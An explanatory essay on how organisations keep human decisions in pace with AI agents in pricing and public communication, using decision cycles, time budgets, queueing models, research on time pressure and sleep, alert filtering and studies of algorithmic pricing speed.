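# Keeping human decision-makers in step with AI-speed competition and public discourse

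## What keeping pace means and why AI makes it harder

Companies, political parties and governments spend much of their time responding to what others do. When a rival cuts a price or a newspaper prints an allegation, someone has to notice, work out what it means, choose a response and carry it out. The response time is the time from the event to the decision-maker's action. A decision-maker keeps pace when the response time is short enough for the response to still matter, for example before the rival moves again or before voters have made up their minds.

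Artificial intelligence (AI) has made keeping pace harder by speeding up only part of the work. An AI agent uses tools such as a web browser or an email account to carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Agents can watch competitors, change prices, and write and publish posts at any hour. The executives and ministers who answer for the results still need sleep, as well as time to read, consult and agree before they act.

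### The decision cycle

A decision cycle is the loop of noticing a change, interpreting it, deciding, acting and checking the result. Its best-known form is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed in the early 1970s. Observing means collecting information, and orienting means interpreting it in light of what one already knows and expects, so two commanders with the same reports may understand the situation differently. The action then changes the situation, and the loop starts again with observing that change.

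Boyd was thinking of combat, and he cared about speed relative to the enemy. In *Patterns of Conflict*, a briefing he first gave in 1976, he argued that success came from upsetting the enemy's loop. A side that can react before the other acts again has a speed advantage, and it gains little from being any faster. Boyd's loop also takes in new observations continually, which lets a side commit late. Managers who use the loop as a slogan for haste are apt to miss this. A company that can see and act within minutes has less reason to decide early, because it can wait for better information and still act in time.

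AI shortens some steps more than others. Software can check a rival's price list every minute, so observation takes almost no time. Action is nearly as quick when the task is digital, such as changing a price or publishing a post. AI speeds up only part of orientation. An agent can compare a price cut with the rival's last ten promotions and summarise the pattern, but much of what the cut means for a particular firm depends on facts that aren't in any system the agent can read, such as a promise to a supplier or the owner's plan to sell the business in spring. The decision has to wait for someone with the authority to make it, unless that person has already delegated that authority to the agent, and people can attend to only so many matters in a day.

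UK companies with 50 to 499 employees took an average of 4.7 weeks to reach a decision after a significant event or opportunity, according to *The Decision Economy*, a study by the British advisory firm FRP. The study draws on a March 2026 survey of 601 senior leaders at such companies, conducted by the pollster Censuswide. Only 30% of the leaders found that time acceptable, and the others put the unnecessary delay at about 1.9 weeks per major decision. These figures are the leaders' own estimates, and FRP has a reason to emphasize delay because it offers consultations on decision timing. Even so, removing all the delay that leaders considered unnecessary would leave roughly three weeks. The study lists several causes of delay, including uncertainty about the options, the time needed to gather information, competing priorities and layers of approval. Of these, AI agents most directly affect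 the time needed to gather information.

### A price cut and a rumour, both at 8 p.m.

In a hypothetical case, a retailer cuts the price of its best-selling coffee machine from £199 to £179 at 8 p.m. on a Tuesday. One competitor makes pricing decisions in daytime meetings, so it can't respond until at least Wednesday. Another has AI agents running that evening, which can match any price down to £185 and must message the on-call manager about anything lower.

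| Step | Daytime company finishes | Company with agents finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the cut | Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Tuesday, 8:05 p.m. |
| Interpret it (margins, stock, past promotions) | 11 a.m. | 8:15 p.m. |
| Decide | 3 p.m., at the pricing meeting | 9 p.m., by the manager on call |
| Change the price | 4 p.m. | 9:01 p.m. |
| Response time | 20 hours | 61 minutes |

The company with agents is about twenty times faster than the daytime company, and the bottleneck has moved to the human decision. That step takes four of the daytime company's twenty hours, or a fifth of the total. In the company with agents, it takes 45 of the 61 minutes, or about three-quarters. The manager takes 25 minutes to look at her phone and another 20 to think. Better software could save at most another quarter of an hour. If the rival had stopped at £185, the agent could have matched the price by about 8:16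 p.m., but only because a person had made that decision weeks before.

Whether responding 19 hours sooner helps depends on what the rival is doing. If the rival's price cut was a one-night promotion that ended at midnight, the daytime company lost a few sales by not responding, while the faster company may have reduced its margin for no benefit. If the rival's own agents revise the price every hour, they will have revised it about twenty times before the daytime company responds.

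Politics is a harder case. Suppose that at 8 p.m. an anonymous account claims that a transport minister held shares in a firm that won a rail contract. In a ministry without agents, a press officer finds the claim in the 7 a.m. media summary. She reaches the minister at 7:30, the minister's broker at 9 and the lawyers at 10. The ministry publishes a statement at 11 a.m., 15 hours after the post. In a ministry with agents, the software flags the post at 8:10 p.m., traces its spread, finds the minister's entry in the register of interests and has draft statements ready by 8:20. But nobody can send them, because the minister is at a dinner until 9:30, she remembers selling the shares but not when, and the broker's office is shut. At 10 p.m. the ministry can truthfully say that she is checking her records. The full answer comes at 10 a.m. the next day, one hour sooner than without agents.

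So the agents save 13 hours on the first public statement but almost no time on the substantive answer, because the missing fact was in an office that was closed. A retailer can reverse a pricing mistake the same evening, but a minister who denies something true has a second, worse story to deal with.

### What agents do unattended in late 2026

Agents of this sort have become a consumer product. OpenAI launched personal agents known as Dots in September 2026. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month and extended them to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, as Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts its user connects. Each one has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge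 (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. A Dot keeps monitoring and working after the user closes the chat.

One of OpenAI's demonstrations follows Boyd's loop closely. A Dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the Dot prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it. The software observes, does most of the orienting, and acts, leaving the person two small decisions.

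OpenAI included those stops deliberately. Keverenge reports that research a Dot starts on its own uses read-only tools, and that users can write rules that block an action or make it wait for permission. Forlini (2026) wrote at the launch, in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, that a Dot contacts its user only when something needs review and stops before sensitive steps such as permanently deleting data or installing software. Each stop makes the Dot wait for a person to respond, and people who face many such requests tend to stop reading them.

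Companies can already buy agents built for teams. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* describes agents that follow a team's workflow across several systems, keep running while staff are offline and request approvals. OpenAI also sells Presence, a service whose agents take approved actions, such as resolving a billing problem. Escalation rules set in advance when these agents must stop and pass a case to a person. A mid-sized retailer could therefore get all the technology needed for the 8 p.m. coffee machine example today.

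Cost held such agents back for a while. A month before the December expansion, OpenAI's head of consumer ChatGPT had described Dots' abilities as "compute-heavy". Forlini reports that the company has since moved Dots' tasks to cheaper models and that, by its own measure, the newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the more demanding everyday tasks. Meta and the startup Instinct sell competing assistants. When every firm in a market can afford round-the-clock monitoring, it gives none of them a lasting speed advantage, and any remaining advantage depends on what their people do with the alerts.

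### Acting faster, deciding faster and deciding well

People often confuse acting faster, deciding faster and deciding well. Acting faster means shortening the time between a decision and its effect, which AI agents do. Deciding faster means shortening the time between an alert and a choice. A company can do this by cutting the waiting, for example by letting an on-call manager decide instead of holding a meeting the next afternoon, or by cutting the thinking and consultation. Cutting the waiting does little harm beyond taking up someone's evening, but cutting the thinking and consultation may do a lot, and response times alone don't show which was cut. Deciding well means choosing sensibly on the information that can be obtained in the time the matter allows, and it may require a slower answer or none.

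In a much-repeated survey of 200 UK chief executives, managing directors and other top executives, 60% said they had less time to make decisions than a year before, Milburn (2026) reported in April in *UK executives report faster decision-making as AI adoption grows*. Milburn named no sponsor, but the press text, in Systems Digest's *UK business leaders say they're forced to act at "AI speed"*, attributes the research to Confluent, which sells software for streaming data in real time. In the same survey, 91% said real-time insights would make them more confident in their decisions, and 67% were planning to invest in real-time dashboards. Confluent's own summary, *Quick Thinking 2.0*, adds that 85% were looking to hire a "Data Streaming Engineer". That figure is hard to believe of British business at large, and it suggests either that the companies surveyed were unusual or that the questions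 invited a yes.

The headline figure is three points higher than in Confluent's survey of UK leaders on the same theme eighteen months earlier, when 57% said they had less time for important decisions (Systems Digest, *Quick Thinking*, 2024). A random sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and the difference between two such samples has a margin of nearly ten, so the rise is no evidence that more executives feel short of time than before. Because the 2026 question was about change over a year, a steady majority could equally mean that time keeps shrinking or that senior people usually feel this way.

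Sim's *Have AI Tools Become Executives New Sounding Boards?* reports on a survey of 200 leaders that can show how executives experience their work, though it did not time any decisions or check how they turned out. In the survey, 59% said that colleagues' use of AI has raised expectations of fast or even instant decisions. That pressure comes from inside the company, so a chief executive can relieve it without having to move faster than competitors. The survey's closest measure of decision quality is regret: 75% regretted decisions made too quickly, and 71% regretted acting too slowly. If all 200 answered both questions, at least 46% regretted both. Making every decision faster would help those leaders avoid acting too slowly but worsen their problem with hasty decisions.

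Leaders also now use AI for advice when making decisions. In its 2026 survey of more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders, Deloitte found that 60% of executives regularly used AI to support their decisions. Sim reports that in the Confluent survey, 65% of respondents felt they had become less collaborative with their peers when making decisions, and 46% would rely on AI advice over advice from colleagues. If respondents answered honestly, part of the gain in speed comes from skipping conversations in which someone might have objected.

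### What sets the pace

How much worse the mismatch will get depends on how quickly AI advances, which is disputed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, expect rapid progress. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, including most of what executives do, will arrive before 2028.

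Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues derive a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of this at less than 4%. They published in haste, warn of possible modelling errors and reached no firm view on why the model's forecast was off. Their new forecast therefore depends heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company. The group's record is respectable, but it has tended to predict faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the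 pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

On the opposing view, technical progress will be rapid but society will not change at the same rate. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will hold back AI's effects more than any limit on its capabilities. In medicine, their example, AI may well find candidate drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and risks to patients, so the useful question is how to speed up testing. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. Business questions also differ in how easily their answers can be checked. Anyone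 can check whether a rival has cut its price to £179, but people may disagree for years about whether starting a price war was wise.

The two camps disagree about open-ended research, but much of what they forecast is compatible, because the first mainly predicts how fast AI will develop and the second how fast its consequences will follow. Company results so far fit the second view better. Estrada (2026), in *AI is moving fast. Can companies keep up?*, cites a McKinsey survey in which only about 37% of respondents said that AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings, mostly by a small amount. A competitor that needs a month for a big decision will make more small moves once its AI agents work through the night, but it will make big ones about as slowly as before.

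Newcomers may behave differently. The payments company Stripe told Fortune that new customer sign-ups had risen 50% in a year, and that the median business among its new customers of 2026 had earned 50% more than the median of the 2025 intake at the same stage. Estrada points out that these figures do not show how much of the improvement AI caused. Still, a firm that starts out with agents has no existing committee schedule to remove first. An established company may compete with both such a firm and a rival as slow as itself, and how long it has to respond depends on which of them has acted.

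## Working out how much time there is and how much is needed

A time budget compares how long a response takes with how long the opportunity or threat lasts. An organisation lists every step from the event to the action, including waits, then times each one and adds them up. Nuclear plants have had to do this carefully because in some fires staff must leave the control room and work equipment by hand before the damage spreads. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, counts the time available from the first cue for an action to the moment when harm follows if nobody has acted. It compares this with the sum of diagnosis time, in which operators study the data and decide, and implementation time, in which they fetch tools, walk to the right place, do the job and check that it worked.

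The guide also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds in time on one attempt out of three shows that the action is feasible. To call it reliable, the plant must show that different crews consistently succeed under varying conditions. Most offices know only that they once answered a similar matter quickly, which shows that a quick answer is feasible but not that it is reliable.

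If a newspaper emails a ministry at 2 p.m. for comment on a story that goes to print at 6 p.m., the ministry has four hours to respond.

| Step | Typical day (minutes) | Bad day (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the email | 15 | 45 |
| Find the facts in the files | 60 | 100 |
| Get the lawyer's view | 30 | 60 |
| Reach the minister and get a decision | 20 | 60 |
| Send the statement | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 135 | 280 |

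On a typical day the ministry has an hour and three-quarters to spare, and on a bad day it misses the deadline by 40 minutes. How often it misses depends on whether the delays happen on the same days. If each step went badly one day in ten, independently of the others, the ministry would miss about one deadline in 500, because at least three steps would have to go wrong at once. But the events behind the newspaper's question may also be keeping the lawyer and the minister busy. If all the steps go badly on the same days, the ministry misses one deadline in ten. It should therefore time the whole sequence on busy days as well as quiet ones, since adding up the typical time for each step leaves out this risk.

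Later guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, on when to abandon a control room, calculates the time for deciding by subtracting two things from the whole time window: the delay before operators have enough evidence to decide, and the time needed for the actions that must follow the decision. In the ministry's bad case, noticing the email and sending the statement take an hour in total, which leaves three hours for work that needs three hours and forty minutes. The guidance also treats reluctance as a separate cause of delay, because operators may know that the criteria for leaving have been met and still hesitate over such a serious step. A minister who must admit a mistake may also hesitate, and few office timetables allow for that.

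Commercial threats seldom come with a stated deadline, so a company has to estimate from past cases how long it has to respond. If a rival's last ten promotions lasted between two and nine days, a response that takes three days to launch would have missed the shortest and reached the longest with six days left.

### Why a busy office is slow

Decision-makers usually have other matters to deal with before they can start on a new one, and a time budget for a single matter leaves out that wait. In the simplest queueing model, a matter spends an average of 1/(capacity − arrivals) hours in an office, including waiting, where capacity and arrivals are both measured in matters per hour. An office that can judge six matters an hour needs ten minutes for each when nothing is waiting, but the total time rises steeply as arrivals approach six an hour.

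| Arrivals per hour | Average time per matter | Average number of matters in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes | 1 |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 2 |
| 5 | 1 hour | 5 |
| 5.5 | 2 hours | 11 |
| 5.9 | 10 hours | 59 |
| 6 or more | The office never catches up | Keeps growing |

When arrivals rise from four to 5.5 an hour, the workload rises by 38% and the time per matter quadruples. Matters arrive irregularly, and the office can't save idle time from a quiet period for a later rush. The less slack it has, the longer each rush takes to clear. An AI agent that monitors rivals and flags more of what they do raises arrivals without raising capacity, so a company already close to its limit may respond more slowly after installing one.

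The formula assumes that matters arrive at random around a steady average, that handling times vary a good deal and that one person takes the matters in order. The first assumption fails when matters arrive in bursts. If a news story sends twenty extra matters to an office that can judge six an hour and normally receives four, the office can clear the backlog at only two an hour, which takes ten hours. The last assumption fails when urgent matters go first. With 5.5 arrivals an hour, of which one is urgent, an office that always takes urgent matters next will finish them in about 21 minutes on average, while the others take two hours and 22 minutes. The overall average is still two hours. Priorities help only if someone can tell which matters are urgent, and the benefit disappears when every sender marks everything urgent.

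Variation in handling times matters as well, and AI can increase it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula, in which the average wait before work starts is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average handling time,

where ρ is the share of capacity in use and c² measures how widely handling times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). In their worked example, a person takes an hour over a task, with little variation. With an AI draft, checking takes half an hour, but 15% of the drafts contain an error that slips through and later costs well over two hours to repair. The average falls to 51 minutes, while c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. When one task arrives every two hours, the average wait before anyone starts work goes up from 33 minutes to about 42.

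Bartolucci and Vivo rightly conclude that average task times can mislead managers, but the delay in their example is smaller than it sounds. The extra nine minutes of waiting almost exactly cancel the nine minutes saved in handling. With their numbers, the total time with AI is at most a minute or so longer than the total by hand, and once tasks arrive more often than about 0.76 an hour, even the wait is shorter with AI. The example is a good reason for a company to record how long repairs take before it counts on a saving, but it isn't a reason to avoid AI drafts.

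### Nights and weekends

An office that is open for ten hours a day is unstaffed for the other 14. An event at a random time has a 14 in 24 chance of falling in that gap, and if it does, it waits seven hours on average for the office to open. Across all events, the average wait before anyone can start reading is 14/24 × 7, or about 4.1 hours. If the office also closes at weekends, the gap from Friday evening to Monday morning lasts 62 hours and raises the average to 13.8 hours.

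The average wait grows with the square of the gap in cover, so the first hours of extra cover shorten it the most. A seven-hour evening shift cuts the average from 4.1 hours to about one, and adding a seven-hour night shift saves only that remaining hour. If a manager instead checks her phone once, halfway through the 14-hour gap, and can deal with what she finds, the average wait falls by half.

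Rivals and journalists don't act at random times, though. A company that knows its competitor's office hours can start a promotion on Friday evening, so that the wait is the full 62 hours. Continuous arrivals also change the queueing calculation. The office with a capacity of six matters an hour can handle four an hour if they arrive only during office hours. If agents send it four an hour all day and night, it receives 96 a day and can judge only 60. Averaged over 24 hours, it can keep up with at most 2.5 an hour.

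### Amdahl's law and the bottleneck that moves

The parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a share p of the total time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose a decision takes ten hours, and AI does eight hours of the work ten times faster while people do the other two at the same speed as before. The eight hours shrink to 48 minutes, so the decision takes 2.8 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast software couldn't make it more than five times faster. Once the decision takes 2.8 hours, halving the human time would save an hour, more than the 48 minutes that further software improvements could save at most.

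The overall speedup is much smaller when AI accelerates a smaller share of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on computer chip design, gives an example where producing a candidate design takes 20% of the time. Making that step 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235. The paper adds that elapsed time depends on which tasks must wait for others and on when people are available, because real work isn't a single line of steps. Running more agents in parallel is also limited. In measured trials, *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that teams of AI agents sped up most on tasks that split into independent parts, though less than Amdahl's law would allow, and sped up almost not at all where each step depended on the one before.

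*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats human judgement as the part of a task that cannot be sped up. In its model, a fixed share of the decisions in any task is new to the agent, so a task twice as large needs twice the human effort, however good the agent is at the rest. Small errors also build up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error only 36.6% of the time, so a person has to check along the way.

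Liang acknowledges that the straight-line result follows from his assumptions, and that automated tests or an agent that learns during the task could break it. His formulas also leave more room for progress than his conclusion suggests. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch between checks above 80%, a person must check every 22 steps if the agent gets 99% of steps right, and every 223 steps if it gets 99.9% right. Human effort still grows in a straight line with the number of steps, but at a tenth of the rate, which matters more to an executive with a fixed working day than the shape of the growth.

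Scientific research offers the best evidence so far of a bottleneck moving in practice. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a September study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined a survey of more than 600 scientists, data from 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised AI models. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week and put most of that time into more research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, because ideas were arriving faster than they could be tested, while about 25% had a smaller one.

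Some of the saved time also goes on checking. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saving on checking its output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, examined half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. They asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for more expertise. Both studies come from companies that sell AI, and Hall notes that Codreanu and colleagues recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users. These weaknesses probably inflate the hours saved more than the backlog, because a backlog is an awkward finding for a company selling AI to scientists.

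Companies also have to wait for the results of experiments. An AI agent can propose fifty promotions in a morning, but a trial in ten shops still takes two weeks, and a finance director still has to decide which of the fifty to test.

### What haste, lost sleep and interruptions do to judgement

If people can't think faster without loss, a time budget has to leave them enough time to think. Experiments suggest that even a generous deadline can do harm. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* reports an experiment with Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns. Virtually everyone could have finished within the milder limit of 20 minutes at a normal pace. People hurried anyway, finished on average with half the time unused, and got significantly more answers wrong than people with no limit. A chief executive who asks for an answer "by five" may therefore get a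 less accurate one, even if that leaves ample time.

Time pressure can make people's decisions much worse. In *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?*, participants chose between medications using figures on benefits and side effects. Time pressure cut the odds of a correct choice by 70%, so someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 55% of the time. Participants under pressure also understood the figures less well, and the effect was large by statistical convention (a partial eta squared of 0.21, where the threshold for "large" is 0.14).

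Time pressure also changes how much risk people take. Lin and Jia (2023), in *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation*, ran a gambling task under three time limits and saw the most risky choices under the tightest. But the direction may depend on the wording. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, an eye-tracking study, found that hurried people looked at less of the information, became more cautious when the options were worded as gains and took more risks when they were worded as losses. A hurried manager may therefore gamble if an agent's alert describes 200 customers lost, but not if it describes 800 kept, which gives whoever writes the alert template more influence over hurried decisions than over unhurried ones.

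Other results are weaker. In *Ubiquitous Working*, time pressure made people work faster and lowered their average accuracy score on a calculation test from 18.61 to 17.17, but had no other significant effect on decision-making or concentration. *The nonlinear effect of time pressure on innovation performance* pooled 40 workplace studies and reported a nonlinear effect, meaning that equal increases in pressure don't always have the same effect. Because it deals with innovation and relies on correlations, it can't show how pressure affects a pricing decision. Puzzles, sums and gambles are also very different from the judgements an executive makes in her own field. Studies of fast strategic decisions in companies come closer to those judgements.

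The evidence on sleep points the same way but is mixed. Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong (2025), in *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, reviewed 25 studies with 2,276 participants. Sixteen linked lost sleep to worse decisions, and six found no significant effect. The review did not pool the results, so it gives no average for the size of the harm. Three of the studies compared several short nights with one night of no sleep, and two of them found the short nights worse. That is a concern for a company with a permanent on-call rota, whose managers repeatedly lose a few hours of sleep. However, *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback* found that two nights of restricted sleep changed none of the three tendencies in its title, and warned that journals in this young field probably favour positive results.

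The evidence on memory is firmer. According to the meta-analyses in *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, losing sleep before learning something reduces memory of it by 0.62 standard deviations, so the average sleepless person would score below about 73% of rested people. Losing sleep after learning has a smaller effect, 0.28 standard deviations. A manager who has been up all night may still choose sensibly between two simple options, but she is in poor shape to absorb a briefing on an unfamiliar subject.

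Instant alerts interrupt people's work. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* draws on earlier reviews to report that people often forget to return to an interrupted task, and that when they do return they take longer and make more mistakes. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* measured laboratory delays of only 485 to 639 milliseconds, which varied with when the interruption came but not with how long it lasted. Length did matter in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, in which people tracked moving dots on a screen. After a 30-second interruption, they identified 2.53 targets on average, barely more than the 2.08 expected from guessing. A live negotiation is more like the dot-tracking task, because it continues while the negotiator reads an alert. These results can't be converted into minutes of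 lost executive time, but they do support holding routine alerts until a natural break.

### Ways to add capacity, and what each costs

Working in shifts closes the overnight gap but means paying more staff. Covering one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time people before allowing for holidays and illness. An on-call rota needs fewer people but interrupts their sleep, so it suits offices that rarely have to wake anyone.

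Deputies shorten the queue. If a second person can judge matters as fast as the first, and either can take the next one, the office with 5.5 arrivals an hour cuts its average time from two hours to about 13 minutes. The office is quick because each of the two is idle for more than half the day, though that idle time can look like waste in a budget. A deputy also needs the authority to decide without ringing the chief executive, or matters will wait in two queues instead of one. *AI is changing leadership faster than organisations are adapting* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 37% of the 775 leaders surveyed by the Conference Board, a business research organisation, said that ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear.

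However quickly AI produces drafts, they help an overloaded office keep up only if they save enough human time. An office that receives eleven cases in a ten-hour day and spends an hour on each falls behind by one case a day. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, an AI-assisted case takes 51 minutes of human time. At that rate, the office would have to use AI for at least seven of the eleven cases to keep up. If checking and repairs took more than an hour per case, using AI drafts would make the backlog grow faster.

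Filtering adds no salary costs, but it means the office misses some matters. An agent that removes 1.5 of the 5.5 hourly arrivals cuts the average time from two hours to 30 minutes. Over a ten-hour day it discards 15 matters, and if one in fifty of those was serious, the office misses a serious matter about every three days. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) presents software that makes the same trade-off, allowing a higher misclassification rate when reviewers reach their limit so that it can send them fewer cases.

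Sending fewer matters upward leaves more of them to junior staff or to agents with authority to act. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assigns each case sent to a human expert a fixed cost for the review, plus a cost of delay that can rise faster and faster as the queue grows. Under those assumptions, it is better to send more cases upward on quiet days and fewer on busy ones. But a customer's complaint might then reach a manager on a quiet Tuesday, while an identical one gets an automatic refusal on a busy Thursday, and the company would have to explain to the second customer that the difference was due to its workload.

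## Watching competitors and choosing which moves to match

Every alert about a competitor adds to the backlog awaiting human judgement, so a monitoring system has to discard nearly everything it collects. The best evidence on how quickly a company should then react comes from pricing, because researchers can record each price change and time each response.

### From a rival's web page to a manager's phone

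Suppose an online retailer sells 200 products that five rivals also sell, and it wants to learn of their price changes within an hour. It first chooses which sources to watch, starting with the rivals' price pages. Advertisements, delivery terms, app release notes, job adverts and company filings can also reveal rivals' plans, and sales staff hear from customers what others have offered them. A source is worth watching only if somebody can name a decision it might change. For example, a rival's job adverts for warehouse staff in Leeds matter mainly to a retailer considering opening there.

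Software takes a snapshot of each price page every hour and compares it with the previous one. With five rivals and 200 products, that makes 24,000 readings a day. Most show no change, and many of the differences aren't price changes. The rival may have redesigned the page, run out of stock or replaced a single item with a pack of two, and some sites show different visitors different prices. A second reading a few minutes later removes some of these errors. It also protects against a rival that drops a price for two minutes at 3 a.m. to see whose software matches it.

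Hourly checks find a competitor's change 30 minutes late on average. Checking more often helps only if the company can respond sooner as a result. The half-hour matters if an on-call manager decides the same evening, but hardly at all if the decision waits for a pricing meeting the next afternoon.

The software first filters alerts with simple rules, such as ignoring changes of less than 2% and products the retailer no longer stocks. It also groups related changes, so a spring sale on 60 garden products appears as one event. A language model can then score the remaining alerts by comparing them with the rival's past behaviour and the retailer's own sales.

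The pipeline ends with a brief for a person to read. For the coffee machine that a rival cut from £199 to £179 at 8 p.m., a useful brief would give both prices and the time, and confirm that a second reading showed the same price. It would also include how long the rival's last ten promotions lasted (two to nine days) and how many of these machines the retailer sells (40 a day). It would then list the options with their estimated daily cost, the latest time a decision would still matter, and the main unknown, which may be the rival's stock level. The brief should also separate the data the software collected from its inferences, because a manager reading it at 9 p.m. has no time to work out which is which.

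### Why most alerts are false alarms

When few alerts matter, even an accurate filter can pass more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the software raises 1,000 alerts, of which 10 matter. The filter passes 90% of those that matter (its sensitivity) and wrongly passes 5% of the other 990 (its false-alarm rate). The manager receives nine real alerts and about 50 false ones. The filter sorts 95% of the alerts correctly, but only about one in seven of the alerts she receives matters.

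| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Real alerts passed | False alerts passed | Share that matter | Checking time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 10 | 990 | 1% | 167 hours |
| 90% | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% | 10 hours |
| 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 50 | 17% | 10 hours |
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% | 3 hours |
| 99% | 20% | 9.9 | 198 | 5% | 35 hours |

Better sensitivity barely changes the manager's workload, while a lower false-alarm rate cuts it by two-thirds. In practice, a company with a given filter can improve one only by worsening the other. If it loosens the filter in the second row until it behaves like the one in the last row, it catches 0.9 more real alerts and spends 25 more hours on checking, or about 28 hours for each extra catch. The extra checking is worthwhile if a missed move could lose the company a major contract, but not if it would mean a week of slightly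 lower sales.

Adding a second filter can help more than improving the first. If another filter with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate reviews the 59 alerts, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it leaves about eight real alerts and two or three false ones. It also misses one real alert, in addition to the one the first filter missed. Running the same language model twice won't give this result, because it will probably make the same mistakes both times.

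Misses are also hard to measure. The original filter discards about 941 alerts, one of which matters, so a manager who inspects 50 of them at random has a 5% chance of finding it. It is easier to work backwards. Each quarter, the company can list the competitors' moves that hurt it and check whether and when the filter passed each one, and how long the alert then waited.

### What hourly prices show

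Most online sellers in Europe tracked competitors' prices, and two-thirds of those used pricing software, according to a 2017 European Commission report cited by Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*. But the firms differ greatly in speed.

For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019, final version 2023) collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. The fastest retailers reacted quickly when slower ones changed a price, which is consistent with software following a fixed rule. They were also the cheapest. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

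Those gaps may have causes other than slowness. A chain that updates its website once a week may also have loyal customers who never compare prices. Brown and MacKay built a model to show how speed alone could produce such a gap between otherwise identical firms. The slow firm knows that the fast one will slightly undercut any price it sets. Cutting its price therefore wins it few customers, so it settles for a higher price and fewer sales. The fast firm can then raise its own price and still be cheaper. Fitted to the five retailers, the model put average prices 5% higher and profits 10% higher than if all of them had set prices at the same moment.

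In the model, when firms can choose how often to reprice, each does better by being faster or slower than its rival than by matching its speed. A retailer that reprices weekly and buys software to catch up with an hourly rival may therefore intensify the price competition that the difference in speed had softened.

Software that follows a rival's price can also go badly wrong when left unsupervised. Brown and MacKay recall two Amazon sellers who based their prices for a book about flies on each other's. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first's, so each full round raised both prices by about 27%. The book reached nearly $24 million, which a price ceiling would have prevented. From a starting price of $100, it would take only 52 rounds to get that high.

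### How a fast firm can make a slow one raise its prices

In a later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) ask what happens if the fast firm also sticks to its rule over time. They measure the speed advantage with alpha, the share of the time between the slow firm's price changes in which the fast firm's reaction is already in place. If the slow firm can reprice every hour and the fast one every 15 minutes, the slow firm's new price goes unanswered for 15 minutes, and alpha is 0.75. If the slow firm reprices daily and the fast one reacts within an hour, alpha is 1 − 1/24, or about 0.96.

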